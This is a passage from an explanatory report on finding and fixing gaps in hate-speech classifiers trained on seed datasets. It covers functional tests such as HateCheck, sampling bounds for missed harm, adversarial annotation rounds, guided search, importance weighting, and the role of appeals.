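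The team tested Perspective API and two versions of BERT, one trained on the Davidson data and the other on the Founta data. The table shows the percentage of examples that each labelled correctly.

| Examples | Trained on Davidson | Trained on Founta | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% |
| All harmless | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% |
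| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Replies that quote hate speech to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Template sentences about women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% |
| Template sentences about disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% |
| Template sentences about Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

The template sentences differ only in the group they name, and the two BERT models only in their training data. The model trained on the Davidson data did worst on sentences naming women, while the one trained on the Founta data did worst on sentences naming disabled people. The Davidson result may come from the labels, because the annotators tended to treat sexist slurs as merely offensive and the HateCheck team counted offensive tweets as harmless.

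A low score on one of these tests shows a team what kind of example to add, but a high score shows only that the classifier lacks that particular weakness. The suite covers seven groups and leaves out humour, which the people interviewed disagreed about. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but drops reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalents in most of those languages.

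The tests also lose their value once their sentences enter the training data. OpenAI trained its 2022 moderation model on some HateCheck sentences, so a good HateCheck score would have been weak evidence that the model could handle new text.

### Labelling a sample of what the classifier passed

The two checks above test for gaps that somebody has already thought of. A team can look for others by having people label a random sample of the items its classifier passed as harmless.

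Suppose that 3,000 passed items contain no harmful one. The true share of harmful items among everything passed, $p$, could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a sample this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.001$$

Up to about 0.1% of passed items may be harmful. The share of all harmful items this represents depends on prevalence. If 1% of all items are harmful, 100,000 items include 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier passes nearly all of the 100,000, and 0.1% of those is about 100, so it may be missing about a tenth of the harmful items.

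| Prevalence | Largest share of harm that could be missed if 3,000 passed items contain none | Clean sample needed to limit the misses to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 3,000 |
| 0.3% | 33% | 10,000 |
| 0.03% | All of it | 100,000 |

Checking 3,000 random items for missed harm is almost useless when only 0.03% of items are harmful, which is close to OpenAI's 2022 figure for self-harm prompts. Such a sample would contain 0.9 harmful items on average. It would contain none 41% of the time, and then even a classifier that flagged nothing would pass.

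Small subgroups are just as hard to check when harm overall is more common. At 1% prevalence, a subgroup that makes up 2% of the harm accounts for 0.02% of all items. Even if the classifier missed all of them, a sample of 3,000 items would have a 55% chance of containing none.

Labellers who share the seed set's narrow idea of harm will also miss harmful examples in the sample. The check can still reveal a kind of harm that nobody on the team had imagined, and a single example is enough to start a search for more.

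### Writing examples to fool the classifier

*Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough published attempt to repair a classifier trained on academic datasets. The team trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 11 public datasets with 468,928 entries, including the Davidson and Founta data. Trained annotators then wrote texts to fool it. After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the new texts added, and the annotators tried to fool that one.

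| Round | What the annotators wrote | Share of entries that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything they thought would fool it | 54.7% |
| 2 | Texts aimed at weak points known from earlier research | 34.3% |
| 3 | Texts based on hateful content they found online | 27.8% |
| 4 | The same, with each annotator assigned a target group | 27.7% |

In rounds 2 to 4, half of the entries were small edits that reversed a text's label, for example by changing the target from black people to the local council. The four rounds produced 41,255 entries, of which 54% were hateful.

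The first classifier misjudged 49.2% of the hateful entries and 64.6% of the harmless ones. (The paper's text swaps these two figures, but only this order fits the total.) By round 4, the figures had fallen to 31.7% and 23.7%. The improvement is hard to measure this way because the annotators became more skilled and the edits were written without feedback from the classifier.

The team therefore also set aside test entries from each round, about half of them by people whose writing was not in the training data. The table shows F1 averaged over the hateful and harmless classes. The top four rows show the classifiers that annotators tried to fool, and the others are comparisons.

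| Training data | Round 1 tests | Round 2 tests | Round 3 tests | Round 4 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| Public datasets and rounds 1–3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Public datasets and round 1, no extra copies | 88.8 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 63.4 |
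| Public datasets and rounds 1–2, no extra copies | 91.1 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 71.6 |
| Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

On HateCheck, accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the fourth. Perspective's accuracy was 77%. The fourth classifier did about equally well on hateful and harmless examples.

These results show that later data can overcome many of a seed set's faults, even when the seeds still make up most of the data. Without extra copies, the public datasets made up about 95% of the training data after three rounds. For the fourth classifier, the team repeated each round 1 example five times and each round 2 example 100 times, which cut the public share to about 35%. A classifier trained without the extra copies scored only one or two points lower.

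But the annotators' habits also entered the data. Adding the round 1 data to training doubled the score on the round 1 tests but left the scores on the round 3 and 4 tests unchanged, so the second classifier had mostly learned round 1's tricks. In round 2, some annotators reused one sentence pattern with different group names, and the team banned this after the classifier quickly learned the pattern. Performance also dropped substantially when the team tested a classifier on entries by annotators whose work was not in its training data.

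Most of the annotators were British and under 30, and they worked from a list of 29 groups. The list contains no political groups, so this process would not have filled the gap that *HateDay* found. The classifier also still misclassified 44.5% of subtly hostile entries in round 4.

The HateCheck score warrants some caution because the weaknesses that annotators targeted in round 2 overlap with those that HateCheck tests. None of the test sets was a random sample of real posts. The work required 20 annotators for up to 12 weeks each at £16 an hour, experts to review disputed entries, and a system that could score each text as it was written.

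### Searching on purpose

People can search for real examples instead of writing them. Attenberg and Provost call this guided learning and compared it with uncertainty sampling on six collections of web pages and forum posts. Guided learning supplied equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and it raised AUC much faster than uncertainty sampling did. When only one page in 10,000 was positive, neither uncertainty sampling nor random sampling could reliably find a single positive page in 10,000 picks.

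Searching for an example can cost more than labelling one. On a collection of forum posts, search and uncertainty sampling gave equal value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In their commercial work, Attenberg and Provost could get several hundred rare pages at about twice the cost of labelling. Searching first and switching to uncertainty sampling once the gains slowed did better than either method alone at the break-even cost.

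However, the researchers only simulated search in these experiments. They drew positive examples at random from labelled data, so every kind of positive example had a fair chance of being drawn. A real searcher who thinks only of hate speech against Muslims will miss hate speech against Hindus. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that their results could be too optimistic because real searchers have biases, and they suggest steering searchers away from examples the classifier already recognises.

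*Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification* also used simulated users and found that adding text search to early sampling supplied rare positive examples without making the classifier generalise worse. It notes that choosing examples selectively has a further drawback, because they no longer give an unbiased estimate of the classifier's performance.

### Weighting the selected examples

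Weighting can correct such estimates. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, apply the same idea as Beygelzimer and colleagues, giving less likely picks more weight, to a fixed pool:

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

$N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the number of examples picked, and $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule chose the $m$-th one. Under random sampling, every weight is 1. With 1,000 picks from a pool of 100,000, the first pick gets a weight of about 0.11 if the rule was ten times as likely to choose it as random sampling, and about 99 if the rule was a hundredth as likely.

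This method, too, requires every item to have some chance of selection. A team can ensure this by making a small share of its picks at random, but 100 random picks from the earlier hypothetical pool would include no hate speech against Hindus about 67% of the time.

In training, the correction helped linear regression, a simple model, but small neural networks performed about the same or slightly worse with it. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel out. A neural network tends to fit its training examples too closely, which makes it look better than it is, while active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes it look worse. These experiments used images of digits and clothing and measured overall performance, so they don't show how weighting would affect the detection of a kind of hate speech missing from the seed set.

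Weighting is more useful for testing, where the researchers found that it did little harm and usually helped. A team that checks items the classifier passed could label more of those just below the threshold and weight the results. But it would then label fewer of the lowest-scoring items, where a subgroup that the classifier confidently misses would be.

Seeds from a keyword search cannot be weighted in this way, because documents without the keyword had no chance of selection. Silcock and Löwe note that the same problem rules out statistical methods for correcting figures calculated with a classifier, such as the share of posts that attack a given group.

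### Relabelling or dropping the seeds

Relabelling corrects wrong labels, as it partly did for tweets in African American English, but adds no missing examples. A team can weaken a false association by adding harmless examples that contain the misleading words, as Jigsaw did with identity terms. Wiegand and colleagues recommend adding random tweets about football to the Waseem and Hovy data and limiting the number of posts by any one author. They warn that this would not fix the other misleading words in the data.

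Dropping the seeds removes their direct influence on training. Comparisons by Vidgen and colleagues suggest that the right time to do this is after the team has collected good replacements. When only round 1 was available, adding the public datasets raised F1 by 19 points on the round 3 tests and by 11 on the round 4 tests. Once round 2 was available, the public data helped little. A classifier trained only on about 8,000 examples from round 2 beat one trained on the public datasets and both rounds by two to three points on the three later test sets.

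This fits OpenAI's warning that academic data helps at the start and may do harm later. However, the comparison also removed round 1, so the public data may not explain the whole difference. Repeating the round 2 examples worked about as well as training on them alone, and it kept the high score on the round 1 tests. A team may therefore be able to reduce the influence of its seed examples by repeating later ones, without losing what the seeds contribute.

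Neither method undoes the seeds' influence on which examples the team collected later. But in this project that influence probably helped, because the annotators were looking for the first classifier's mistakes.

### Who can name an unknown gap

Silcock and Löwe point out that a team cannot search for a gap it doesn't know about, so they rely on the rule for choosing which examples to label. With discriminative active learning, the classifier caught most examples of the kind missing from the seed set on both of their tasks, although no one had named that kind. On the news task, however, its F1 was lower than with any other rule except random sampling.

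People outside the team may know of cases that the seed set missed. Staff at the organisations that Röttger and colleagues interviewed had noticed that moderation systems remove posts that quote abuse to condemn it. The HateCheck tests confirmed this, with Perspective labelling only 15.6% of such examples correctly. The interviewees also described abuse aimed at people for being both black and female, which HateCheck does not yet test. In *HateDay*, hate speech about caste appeared only in the Indian sample, and a team outside India might not think to search for it.

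Complaints can also reveal harm that the seed set missed. One advertiser complained to Attenberg and Provost about the pages where her ad had appeared, and those pages became training data.

Appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals, since people have no reason to appeal when a platform wrongly leaves their posts up. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) argues that appeals are a good way to set a minimum number of errors but a poor way to estimate the total, because the people who appeal are not typical. If a platform removes 10,000 posts and reverses 120 of those decisions on appeal, at least 120 removals were wrong by its own rules, and the true number could be much higher. Appeal reviewers also share the platform's policy and training, so they may uphold mistakes that follow from either.

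An expert interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) considered a good appeals process essential because errors may be systematically biased. The people most affected are well placed to point them out. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook removed, cites research in which transgender and African American users, as well as political conservatives, experienced moderation more often than others. It also notes that platforms don't always explain removals adequately, which makes it harder for users to say what went wrong. Hartmann and colleagues warn that systematic errors can damage the trust of users from marginalised groups, and people who have lost trust may not bother to appeal.

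There is little direct evidence that appeals have closed a gap in a classifier. The case for asking affected communities is stronger, because HateCheck turned their reports into tests that classifiers then failed. A team that filters pretraining data can't use appeals or community reports unless it publishes what it removed. Otherwise, the owner of a removed web page gets no notice and has nothing to appeal, so the team has to rely on its own samples of what the filter kept and removed.
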